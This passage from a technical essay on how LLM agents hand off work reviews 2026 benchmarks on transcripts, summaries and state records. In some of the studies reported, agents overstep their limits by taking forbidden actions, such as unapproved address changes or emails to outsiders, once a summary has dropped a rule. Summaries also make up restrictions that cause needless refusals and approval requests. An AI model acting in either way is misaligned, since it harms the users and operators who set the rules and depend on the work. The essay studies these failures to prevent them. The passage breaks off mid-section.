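Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, published in April 2026, describes a system that investigates security alerts. A Director decides what to ask, Experts search the data and a Critic checks their findings. An investigation can take hundreds of model calls and produce megabytes of output. Slack passes no message history from one agent run to the next and relies on three records instead:

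| Record | Written by | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal | Director | Decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses, with priorities and references to evidence |
| Review | Critic | The Experts' findings, each with a credibility score from 0 to 1 |
| Timeline | Critic | The most plausible sequence of events, and up to three important gaps |

Unlike PACT, the Journal labels confirmed findings and hypotheses separately, which helps later agents avoid treating a guess as a fact. Every finding must cite the tool call behind it, so the Critic can read the Expert's query and the data it returned. Of 170,000 findings, the Critic rated about 63% as highly plausible or better and 26% as less than plausible. Findings without credible support don't go into the Timeline.

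If those ratings are about right, a system that passed on every Expert's conclusions unchecked would give other agents a dubious claim roughly a quarter of the time. However, the ratings come from another model, and Slack doesn't compare them with human judgments. It also doesn't compare the whole design with one that keeps the history.

Slack warns that sharing too much encourages confirmation bias, and its own example, an alert about a suspicious kernel module, shows the risk. The Director wrote "Preliminary assessment: false positive" in the Journal, then prepared a query for an Expert. Five minutes later it noted that all four Experts agreed on a false positive. Every agent receives the Journal, so an Expert who started after the first entry could read the expected verdict before looking at the data. The verdict was correct, but the agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions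 would be. If agents use a shared record to check one another's work, it may need to hide some entries from the agents doing the checking.

### The objection from information theory

If records and messages only condense what the sender has read, it may seem better to give one agent everything. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this argument precise. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message produced from C. Once C is known, M adds nothing about Y. The data processing inequality then says that

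I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The same holds for errors. Let P(X) be the lowest error rate that any decision rule can achieve when it sees only X. Any rule that works from M also works from C, because someone with C can first produce M and then apply the rule. So P(C) ≤ P(M). An ideal report agent could read all 38 entries about order 7718, write the state record itself and act on it, so it can't do worse with the transcript than with the record.

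Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, giving one agent and several teams the same maximum number of tokens for reasoning. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers pass their results along, and a final agent combines them. These are averages over two question sets and four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families:

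| Reasoning budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams lead at 100 tokens, but neither design can reason usefully with so few, and most of that lead comes from the Gemini models, whose budget was only approximate. With enough room to reason, the single agent beats the sequential team by about four points. Debate nearly catches up at the largest budget. In debate, each agent tries the whole question itself instead of depending on a chain of messages.

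Lost information explains only some of this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions from the harder set. On 23 of these, the team had written the correct answer in its reasoning but did not return it. On the other 101, the correct answer never appeared, although an earlier step may still have dropped a fact that led to it.

### When a shorter message still helps

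The inequality means that an ideal reader could learn at least as much about the answer from the context C as from the message M, but models are not ideal readers. Tran and Kiela write C̃ for the part of C that an agent effectively uses, and M can contain more about the answer than C̃ does. A shorter message can therefore help when the sender, or a program, has extracted more from the long context than the receiver would by reading it.

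In Guo and colleagues' experiments, models that often failed when given the parcel log made no errors when given a list of final slot contents. The list added no information to the log, but the models did better because they no longer had to work out the final contents themselves. PACT probably outperforms free conversation for a similar reason, since its agents score higher even though its records contain less text.

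Tran and Kiela damaged the input to find the point where a team overtakes a single agent. With Qwen3-30B and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent did better when they masked 30% of the words or replaced them with random ones, but the sequential team did better at 70%. When they deleted words instead, the single agent kept a small lead at the highest level, and when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, it led at every level. A long transcript consists mostly of irrelevant but readable text, so this result is a weak reason not to assume that a team will handle one better. However, both designs apparently received the damaged input, so the experiment doesn't test the case more favorable to teams, in which the sender reads clean material that the receiver would have struggled with.

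The theorem also assumes that one agent could have had the whole context. In the split-evidence setting, each agent holds facts that the other lacks, so a message can only add to what the receiver knows. The same applies when the shop's fraud check uses a database that the other agents aren't allowed to open. In such cases, giving one agent the whole context isn't an option, so the designer can only improve the message.

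### Passing vectors instead of text

Some researchers want agents to communicate without text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods that pass a model's internal vectors directly to another model. These can be embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), the hidden states that layers compute from them, or the key-value cache, which stores processed context so the model doesn't have to read it again. The receiver can skip some or all of the reading, and the vectors may preserve doubts and alternatives that a sentence leaves out. Liu puts the content of a single token at no more than about 17 bits and the raw capacity of a hidden state at over 40,000, but not all of that capacity is necessarily useful, and a message can have many tokens. The vectors also come from the sender's context, so the data processing inequality applies to them too. These methods need access to the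 models' internals and work most easily between models with the same architecture. People can't read the exchange, and code can't check it for a missing order number or receipt. The methods are therefore a poor fit for a bank that must prove it made every check, though they could suit closely linked steps whose intermediate messages nobody needs to inspect.

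## Taking over another agent's unfinished work

Normally, each agent in the shop finishes its step before the next agent starts. But an agent can stop partway through, for example because the run crashes or a developer moves the job to a stronger or cheaper model. The agent that takes over then has to continue the same step.

Suppose the address agent stops after entry 35. The order system has refused the change because order 7718 is locked, but the agent expects the lock to clear in a few seconds and has decided to retry. The recorded result, "error: order locked", doesn't include that expectation, and the schema has no field for the decision to retry. A receiving agent might therefore mistake the lock for a deliberate hold and tell the customer that the change is impossible.

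### The argument for full transcripts

In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published a blog post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to a summary of the post, *Cognition / Devin*, Yan wants agents to share full transcripts instead of single messages. He argues that every action carries unstated decisions, so agents that can't see one another's actions will make decisions that conflict.

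In Yan's example, a main agent splits the job of building a copy of the game *Flappy Bird* between two sub-agents. One makes a background in the style of *Super Mario Bros.*, the other makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game, and the main agent has to combine them. Copying the original request to both sub-agents wouldn't solve the problem, because in a real system the main agent has already called tools and settled details that affect what each subtask means.

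jxnl.co's *Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, sets out what full sharing requires. Each sub-agent should see everything the main agent saw and did, and the final agent should see everything from all the agents before it. Even then, agents that work at the same time can make conflicting choices. Yan therefore recommended one agent that works through the task in order, with one continuous context.

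Long tasks eventually overfill that context, so Yan proposed using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model to do this. In *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, Kellogg (2025) objected that this is already a multi-agent system. The compressing model also brings back the original risk, because it can preserve an unstated decision only if it identifies it. LangChain's *How and When to Build Multi-Agent Systems* instead distinguishes agents that mainly read from agents that write. Two agents that search different databases, for example, don't produce code that could conflict.

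Yan revised the advice ten months later in "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", which Cognition (2026) announced on April 22. Cognition's blog now describes a narrower class of systems that works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents can advise, but they shouldn't make competing changes.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes a workflow at Cognition in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer deliberately starts without the writer's history, looks at the changes and finds any other context itself. It catches an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe. The writer, which still has the user's instructions, decides which of the reported bugs to fix.

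When a cheaper model in Cognition's system asks a stronger one for advice, the stronger model receives a copy of the cheaper model's entire context, because a selection might leave out something important. An early version gave disappointing results because the cheaper model was bad at judging when to ask for help and what to ask about.

The company therefore gives one kind of receiving agent none of the history and another kind all of it. It doesn't report how many bugs a reviewer with the full history would catch, so its figures don't show that starting without the history is better. Three experiments from 2026 compare such choices directly, but only when one agent takes over from another, not when two agents write at once. For parallel work, the best evidence so far is Mao and colleagues' DELM system, whose coding agents shared short log entries and files and scored higher than a single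 agent. This result is evidence against Yan's original advice, but not against the need to share decisions.

### A record and a transcript of equal length

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, introduced HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks that one model starts and another continues. In 739 of them, GPT-5 does the first part and one of six other models takes over. These tasks are synthetic and come in three kinds:

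- In 205 tasks, the receiver has to keep track of choices and changing facts from a conversation.
- In 386 tasks, it works with a simulated order service. In many of these, the sender has already changed a delivery address, and the receiver has to report this without making the change again.
- In 148 tasks, it reports on unfinished coding work, including test results and failed attempts.

GPT-4.1 turned each history into a state record and a prose summary. The researchers matched the summary and the recent part of the transcript to the record's length in tokens, so the differences among the three aren't due to length. They also ran the receivers with the full history. A receiver passed a task only if it met all the criteria, which numbered 8 to 17 depending on the kind of task.

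| Tasks passed | Recent transcript | State record | Full history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Every receiver did best with the full history, as Yan would expect, but the choice of tasks favored the full history. Li and colleagues started with 1,130 candidate tasks and discarded those on which a test model scored too low with the full history or too high with the recent transcript.

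With the summary, GPT-5.4 passed 42.8% of the tasks, fewer than with the recent transcript, partly because the researchers had to cut off 284 of the 739 summaries to fit the length limit. On 429 conversation and order tasks with complete summaries, the share of criteria GPT-5.4 met was still 3 percentage points higher with the record than with the summary. The same model wrote the records and the summaries, so the record's fixed structure seems to have helped somewhat.

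When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the target state, meaning the correct values, it passed 85.3% of the tasks, 27 points more than with the full history. The full history contains the events that lead to those values, but the receiver has to work out the current state from them, as in Guo and colleagues' parcel logs. A real record writer doesn't have the target values to copy, but the gap suggests that a better record could outperform the full history, even though GPT-4.1's records didn't.

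### What the record improved and what it didn't

The scores for individual criteria, averaged over the six receivers, show where the record helped.

| Criterion met | Recent transcript | State record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main choice from the conversation | 83.6% | 93.1% |
| Completed actions in the order service | 77.3% | 87.3% |
| Details of test results | 12.6% | 38.9% |
| Running total | 75.0% | 68.4% |
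| Language for the reply | 62.2% | 51.5% |
| No more than one address-change call | 95.5% | 95.3% |

The record preserved settled choices and finished work well. The running total became less accurate, possibly because it changes during the conversation and an error in the record carries forward.

Better reports of completed actions did not lead to fewer repeated actions. In 19 order tasks, both the record and the recent transcript explicitly listed the address change as done, yet receivers repeated it in 2 of 114 runs with the record and in none with the transcript. In one of those two runs, Qwen made the change again and then stopped without delivering the report, although it had delivered one when given the transcript. Across all order-service runs, 2,316 with each kind of context, receivers repeated a change 18 times with the record and 12 times with the transcript. These counts are too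 small to show that records cause repetition, but they do show that a receiver can repeat a change its record correctly lists as done, unless code prevents it.

Kimi K2 got 67 more tasks completely right with the record than with the recent transcript, but the average share of criteria it met fell from 82.8% to 79.5%. It did worse on many of the other tasks, especially in the order service, where its average score fell by 9.4 points. Whether the record was an improvement for Kimi depends on whether partly correct results have any value.

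The record's advantage also depends on the scoring rule. Li and colleagues tried a stricter rule that also required the receiver to put the correct order status in a field for tool observations. GPT-5.4's pass rate was still 6.1 points higher with the record than with the recent transcript. The other five models' pass rates were now 3.9 to 9.9 points lower with the record, although only Qwen's 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

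Lost information probably doesn't explain this reversal, because receivers filled in the response's separate order status field correctly about equally often with the record (93.3%) and the transcript (93.6%). They seem to have known the status but left it out of the extra field. Still, one additional requirement reversed the result for most of the models, which is a reason not to rely on the exact pass rates.

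### Finding the relevant code

The other 300 tasks in HSC-Bench come from real coding runs. GPT-5 starts investigating a software issue, and after ten actions the receiver has to list the files and lines that matter. The score is line-F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed lines that are relevant) and recall R (the share of relevant lines that the receiver listed):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

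The six receivers scored between 0.031 and 0.147 with the recent transcript and between 0.189 and 0.263 with the state record. Each receiver gained at least 0.114. The record helped because it contained more of the relevant file paths that the sender had come across, an average of 93.0% compared with 12.6% in the recent transcript. In one task, the sender looked at the code for keyboard input and then moved on to a related file. GPT-5.4 missed the keyboard code when it had only the recent transcript, but found it with the record.

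This is good evidence against passing on only the latest messages. Li and colleagues didn't test the full history on these tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether a record beats a full transcript. The receivers also had to answer using only the issue and the inherited context, whereas a working coding agent can search the repository.

### Starting again from the edited files

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested receiving agents that could search, edit and run the code. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check each repair. Qwen3.6-27B started each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. This produced 181 handoff points.

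At each point, three models took over separately: another copy of Qwen, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Every receiver got the original issue and the files as Qwen had left them. The researchers varied only the account of the earlier work:

- **Files only:** no account at all.
- **Transcript:** everything Qwen had done and seen up to the interruption.
- **Summary:** free prose, written by Qwen.
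- **State record:** code filled in the changed files, the latest test command and its result. Qwen added its understanding of the problem, remaining doubts, notes on what to undo and a recommended next action.

The table gives the share of handoff points at which the receiver solved the task, with the median number of events in parentheses. An event is one model action or one tool result.

| Receiver | Files only | Transcript | Summary | State record |
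| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Giving the receiver any account of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20% to 59%. Without one, receivers had to inspect the changed files, run tests again and work out what Qwen had been trying to do. KC and Budathoki call this extra work handoff debt. The transcript saved the most events, even though the median first prompt was 87,000 characters long with it, compared with about 10,000 with the summary or the record. The figures leave out the work of writing the summaries and records.

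The gains in solved tasks are less certain. They were statistically significant for all three receivers with the transcript, but only for Devstral with the summary or the record. These tests also somewhat overstate significance, because they treat the 181 handoff points as independent when many come from the same task.

Much of Devstral's improvement with the summary came from not breaking code that already worked. At 61 of the handoff points, Qwen had already solved the issue, but its run had not ended. Given only the files, Devstral kept the solution intact in 77.0% of these cases, compared with 98.4% when it had the summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with the summary. On the 110 unfinished tasks, the summary raised its success rate only from 13.6% to 16.4%, while the transcript raised it to 24.5%.

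An account of the sender's work is most useful after a failed test, because the files show what the sender changed but not why. In the 31 cases where Qwen had responded to a failure, the transcript raised the successor's success rate by 12.9 percentage points if the successor was also Qwen, and by 19.4 points if it was Devstral. When the sender had made only a first edit, there was less to pass on, and the transcript raised a Qwen successor's success rate by just 1.3 points, while the record didn't help.

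No form of account was best in every task. In one task from the Sphinx documentation tool, only the receiver with the transcript succeeded. In another, only the receiver with the record succeeded, because the record identified the bug, the relevant test and the sender's doubts about its own partial fix. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the receivers with the transcript and the summary succeeded, but the one with the record failed because the record's field for test results didn't make clear whether the tests had passed.

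### Switching to a stronger or cheaper model

In *Handoff Debt*, the sender and the receivers were open models of similar size. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied switches between clearly unequal models. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each pair was tested in both directions, with seven possible switch points in the first half of a typical run. Again, every receiver got the original issue and the edited files.

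These are the results when the cheaper model started and the stronger one took over. Costs are averages per task.

| Passed to the stronger model | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Summary by the cheaper model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Summary by the stronger model | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
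| No history | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| *Cheaper model alone* | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

Removing the weaker model's transcript raised the share of solved tasks by about 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT. For Claude, removing the transcript was not clearly better than using a summary by the cheaper model, since the 0.6-point difference is within noise.

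In the other direction, the stronger model started and the cheaper one finished.

| Passed to the cheaper model | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript | 65.6% | $0.51 | 81.0% | $0.41 |
| Summary by the stronger model | 66.8% | $0.52 | 79.8% | $0.43 |
| Summary by the cheaper model | 63.7% | $0.53 | 80.4% | $0.42 |
| No history | 60.9% | $0.59 | 75.4% | $0.43 |
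| *Cheaper model alone* | 54.6% | $0.41 | 63.6% | $0.05 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 75.8% | $0.85 | 85.8% | $0.47 |

Here, removing the transcript lowered the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT. The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences between the full transcript and no history exclude zero. The figures for each model alone differ between the two tables because each table covers only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

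The source of the extra cost also depended on which model took over. When Opus took over, each step cost 2.2 times as much with the full transcript as with Haiku's summary, while the number of steps was similar. When Haiku took over without a history, it needed 1.6 times as many steps as with Opus's summary, presumably because it had to repeat work Opus had already done. The dollar amounts depend on current prices and caching discounts, but longer inputs and repeated work would add some cost under any pricing.

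### Why a weaker model's history can do harm

Ganz and colleagues suggest that the stronger model anchors on the weaker model's wrong turns. A long context could also make the stronger model less accurate, but this can't be the main problem for the GPT pair, because Sol did only about a point better with Luna's summary than with its transcript, even though the summary was far shorter.

The step counts fit the anchoring explanation better. Luna had taken about ten steps before the switch. Sol then took about seven more with the transcript, eight with Luna's summary and fifteen with no history. Sol apparently accepted much of Luna's account and stopped early, but when it had no history, it investigated the issue itself and solved more tasks. In the Claude pair, Opus took about as many steps with Haiku's transcript as with no history, so early stopping doesn't explain why it did worse with the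 transcript.

Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%. Switching late worked less well than switching early for both model pairs. With the full transcript, the stronger Claude model closed 57% of the gap between the two models after an early switch but only 39% after a late one. For GPT, the figures were 44% and 30%.

The weaker model's edits may also be part of the problem. Ganz and colleagues calculated what would happen if the stronger model discarded both the history and the edited files and started the task from scratch. By construction, its success rate would equal that of the stronger model alone, 79.2% for Claude and 83.7% for GPT. The average cost, including the wasted work, would be $0.90 for Claude and $0.51 for GPT. For Claude, restarting would be cheaper and more successful than continuing from the full transcript.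 For GPT, it would cost one cent more than continuing from the files without a history, and its success rate would be four percentage points higher.

Hard tasks may be an exception. On issues that take a person more than an hour, Opus cost less when it took over with a summary or no history than when it worked alone from the start, and these handoffs closed 65% to 74% of the gap between the two Claude models. But there were only about 24 such tasks at each switch point, and Opus alone still solved more of them.

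### When the information arrives late

A stronger receiver can do well with a weaker model's transcript. Ganz and colleagues also tested 535 tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time. Opus closed 86% of the gap between the two models when it took over from Haiku with the full conversation, while Haiku closed only 31% when it took over from Opus. The receiver's ability matters most in these tasks because the sender never sees the last requirement and so can't solve the task itself.

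On 200 difficult web-research questions, Sol closed 95.8% of the gap when it took over from Luna. The search results in Luna's transcript saved Sol about three calls per question compared with a fresh start, but the longer input made the handoff more expensive than restarting. These extra tests used only full transcripts, so Sol might have done equally well with a short list of the pages and facts Luna had found.

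### What makes a history worth passing on

The three experiments' results on full transcripts seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in how much information the receiver has without the transcript. In the 739 continuation tasks of HSC-Bench, it has almost none. It can look up an order, but not which plan the user chose. In the two coding studies, the receiver has the edited files and the original issue in every condition, and it can rerun a test if the transcript that recorded it is missing. This is probably why an account of earlier work mainly saved effort in *Handoff Debt*, with smaller gains in solved tasks.

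It may also explain why the record clearly beat the summary in HSC-Bench but not in *Handoff Debt*. A coding agent can often open a file to recover a detail that the summary left out. HSC-Bench also asks for answers in named fields. For the coding reports, the model that wrote the record received the names of those fields, but the model that wrote the summary did not.

If the files preserve the work, the transcript's value depends more on the sender's judgment. Haiku benefits from Opus's reasons for an edit but can mislead Opus with its own. The receiver's ability also matters, because a strong model can work out missing reasons that a weak one can't. Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks from the files alone, gained the most from the transcript.

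Ganz and colleagues' design can't separate these two factors, because in both pairs the receiver is stronger whenever the sender is weaker. A clearer test would give the same weak transcript to several receivers of different ability. KC and Budathoki came close to such a test by also using Gemma and Devstral as senders. The transcript reduced the median number of events in all nine combinations of sender and receiver. For the additional combinations, however, they report only effort, not solved tasks, and Sol's early stopping shows that less effort isn't necessarily good.

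None of these experiments directly tests Yan's claim about unstated decisions. The choices in HSC-Bench are explicit, so a record writer can copy them. The Sphinx task that was solved only with the transcript may have depended on an unstated decision, but it is a single case. The experiments also don't test a record that contains the sender's evidence but not its conclusions, which is a promising compromise for switches to a stronger model. Ganz and colleagues' summaries were free prose, and the instructions didn't ask the writer to separate evidence from conclusions.

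For order 7718, such a record would include the attempted change, the error and the customer's original message, including the request for email. If a stronger model takes over after entry 35, I would leave out the note that the lock should clear in a few seconds and let the receiver check the lock. If the receiver is weaker, I would probably keep the note but mark it as the first agent's guess.

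## Whether the recorded state governs the next action

In HSC-Bench, a few receiving agents repeated an address change that their record correctly listed as done. A record can fail to govern the next action in two ways. The agent writing it can reduce a firm rule to a passing remark, or the next agent can read a correct record and act against it. A better record fixes only the first problem. To fix the second, developers have to change how the record reaches the agent or have code check the agent's actions against it.

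### Rules that turn into remarks

Suppose the shop's policy agent finds that the fraud team must approve the new address for order 7718 before anyone enters it, and that the team hasn't answered yet. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, represent such a restriction with four fields:

- **Stop status:** the agent must not change the address yet.
- **Prerequisite:** somebody has to approve the new address.
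- **Owner:** the fraud team can give that approval.
- **Fallback:** in the meantime, the agent may request approval and tell the customer about the delay.

Suppose the address agent receives only the line "fraud approval outstanding, should be a formality". The agent would know that approval is pending, but not that it must wait for approval before making the change.

Sun and colleagues tested this with invented office tasks, such as sharing a vendor summary that still lacks security approval. One model call read the full policy and identified the restriction, a second wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action based on the handoff, without seeing the full policy. The first call identified the restriction correctly in all 1,296 runs, so any later failure came from the handoff or the agent that read it. The researchers wrote conditions that each pushed the handoff writer in one of five directions.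 They counted a restriction as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it or left out a part the next agent needed. The table shows the most damaging condition for each direction.

| How the handoff changes the restriction | What it could look like in the shop | Restrictions weakened | Forbidden actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compression over several steps | "Address change, fraud check" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
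| Ownership deferral: the duty moves to the next agent | "Address agent to confirm approval if needed" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence: repeated claims of low risk | "All agree that this is routine" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: the rule becomes a detail of a plan | "Change address today, sort out approval on the way" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution: an old approval stands in for a new one | "Fraud team approved a similar change last week" | 38.3% | 24.2% |

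Each condition had a control with the same tasks and models, but its handoff carried over the original restriction directly. In the controls, handoffs weakened no restrictions and agents took no forbidden actions.

Compression weakened almost every restriction but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. One likely reason is that the measure of weakening is broad and includes handoffs that keep the instruction to stop but omit the fallback. Ownership deferral, by contrast, leaves the decision to the agent whose job is to finish the task. The comparison is rough because the compressed handoffs came from a simulated series of stages and the deferred ones from a single stage.

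Compression that had to keep a fixed schema weakened 27.8% of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions. This is some of the clearest evidence for using named fields in handoffs, since a field called "stop status" is harder to leave out of a summary than a sentence is.

### Putting the rule back

Sun and colleagues next replayed 64 damaged handoffs with and without repairs, in 128 runs per version. Restoring all four fields cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0%. The share of runs in which the acting model recognized the restriction rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

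A separate test, with newly written handoffs and 64 runs per row, shows how much each field contributes.

| Added to the damaged handoff | Forbidden actions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Owner only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Adding the fact that approval was missing hardly helped, while adding an explicit stop was enough by itself. But this result is partly due to the acting model's instructions, which were to treat the handoff as authoritative, choose a safe alternative if it contained an explicit blocker, and not treat caveats as obstacles. An agent with more freedom might be more likely to stop when approval is missing, or less likely to obey an explicit stop.

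The acting model could also avoid the mistake without a better handoff. A mild instruction to check for authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the restrictions in the handoffs were still weakened. In the shop, that instruction would protect only the address agent's step. If the same record then goes to the report agent, it may tell the customer that approval is a formality.

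The rates in these tests don't predict how often ordinary handoffs fail, because most conditions put deliberate pressure on the writer. The rates also vary greatly between models. Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden actions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took them in 43.1% of runs without reasoning and 58.3% with it.

### What ordinary summaries drop and invent

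A plain request for a short summary can be enough to lose a rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) set a rule early in a conversation, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, let many routine turns follow, and then asked for something the rule forbade. With the full conversation in context, none of the seven models broke the rule. After the conversation was summarized once, they broke it in 30% of runs. Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so summarizing had removed much of the rule's effect.

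In 81 runs that three other models reviewed, the agent never broke the rule when the summary had kept it (18 runs), but broke it 40% of the time when the summary had dropped it (63 runs). Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. Three different agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, while GLM-5.1 itself broke it in 53% of runs when DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the summary.

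Chen used very short summaries, but violations fell from 28% to 7% as the limit rose from 15 to 300 words. Compliance with company-specific rules declined far more than compliance with general safety norms, which models tend to follow without a reminder. The shop's requirement for fraud approval is company-specific, so a model has no reason to follow it without a reminder.

If the rule exists as a quotable sentence, code can keep its exact wording outside the summary and reinsert it after the summary is written. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, and the agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed.

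Summaries can also contain rules that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) used an exact list of permissions to check summaries that two small open models wrote for their own later use. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. False approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the two copies of Claude that looked for these errors read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

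A false approval typically arises when a summary records an approval but omits its later withdrawal. Chu replayed such cases from the handoff, replacing the false sentence with neutral text. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, though a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Removing an invented restriction had no reliable effect on new tasks. Often the agent had already asked for approval of the wrong target and been refused, so it still didn't know which target was allowed. Stating the true permission, including the right target, stopped most of the needless requests for approval.

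Many invented restrictions seem to have come from one vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user require it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new wording would be risky in a workplace where some approval rules are unwritten.

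These are rare errors in small models, but Chu cites OpenAI reports of similar errors during the training of larger models. In one case, the successor followed task restrictions that the earlier instance had made up.

### Steps, statuses and receipts

An agent can also go wrong with a complete and correct record. To measure this, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, kept the task fixed and varied only how forcefully its state reached the agent. They define that state as a task-state machine:

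G = (V, E, σ, α)

- V is the set of steps.
- E is the set of prerequisites. An edge from u to v means that v has to wait for u.
- σ gives every step a status, which is TODO, BLOCKED, DONE or CANCELLED.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again in the current request.

Code derives each step's status from events. A step is CANCELLED if the user canceled it, DONE if a valid receipt for it exists, BLOCKED if a prerequisite is unfinished, and TODO otherwise. In the shop, the code would therefore mark the address change DONE based on receipt c-5521, not the agent's closing note.

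A valid receipt in this study combines a code for the step with a number for the current request. The request number prevents an agent from presenting an old receipt as new work. Receipt c-5521 identifies the change but not the request, so a shop that copied this design would also store the request number. Even then, a receipt only proves that an action ran. If the agent had entered 41 Mill Lane by mistake, the order system would have returned an equally valid receipt.

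### One repeated request at four levels

Zhang and colleagues compared four levels of influence:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only the instructions and the conversation so far.
- **Displayed checklist:** code adds an accurate list of all steps and their statuses to every user message.
- **Directive:** code works out which step the message concerns and adds one instruction about it.
- **Enforcement:** the agent receives the directive, and code also refuses any action that conflicts with the state.

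Enforcement is similar to STAGE's code-owned transitions, except that it controls individual actions instead of the choice of the next node. This pseudocode shows one turn:

```
step, repeat_ordered = match(message, steps)       # one model call
status = derive_status(step, receipts)             # ordinary code

if status == CANCELLED:  directive = "Cancelled. Decline."
if status == BLOCKED:    directive = "Blocked. Say what is missing."
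if status == TODO:       directive = "Eligible. Do it now."
if status == DONE:
    if repeat_ordered:   directive = "Repeat authorized. Do it again."
    else:                directive = "Already done. Do not repeat it."

action = call_agent(transcript, message, directive)

if action conflicts with the state: refuse(action) # enforcement only
else: receipts.add(run(action))
```

Suppose the address on order 7718 has already been changed to 14 Mill Lane, Leeds, and the shop charges a fee for every change. An hour later the customer asks for the same change again, in a new request with a new number. The agent should confirm the earlier change and leave the order alone.

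| Level | What the agent has | What can happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | The earlier change and its receipt, somewhere in the history | The agent checks that the order has no label yet, finds that the rules allow a change, and makes it again |
| Displayed checklist | The line "change address: DONE, c-5521" next to the new message | The agent often confirms the earlier change but may still repeat it |
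| Directive | "Address change already done. Do not repeat it." | The agent usually obeys, but nothing prevents a second change |
| Enforcement | The same directive | If the agent tries to change the address anyway, code refuses and the customer pays no second fee |

If the customer instead writes that the house number should be 41, the agent ought to change the address again. The matching call must identify this message as an explicit order to repeat the step. If it doesn't, the directive will be wrong, and any code that enforces it will block a change the customer needs.

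### How much each level helped

In the main test, a user led an agent through a purchasing project over 44 turns, asked for steps out of order and canceled one. Each conversation contained six traps, including two repeated requests like the one about order 7718. Strict success required the agent to handle every step in the conversation correctly. These are the results for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects. The last column comes from 50 conversations per level and the others from 128.

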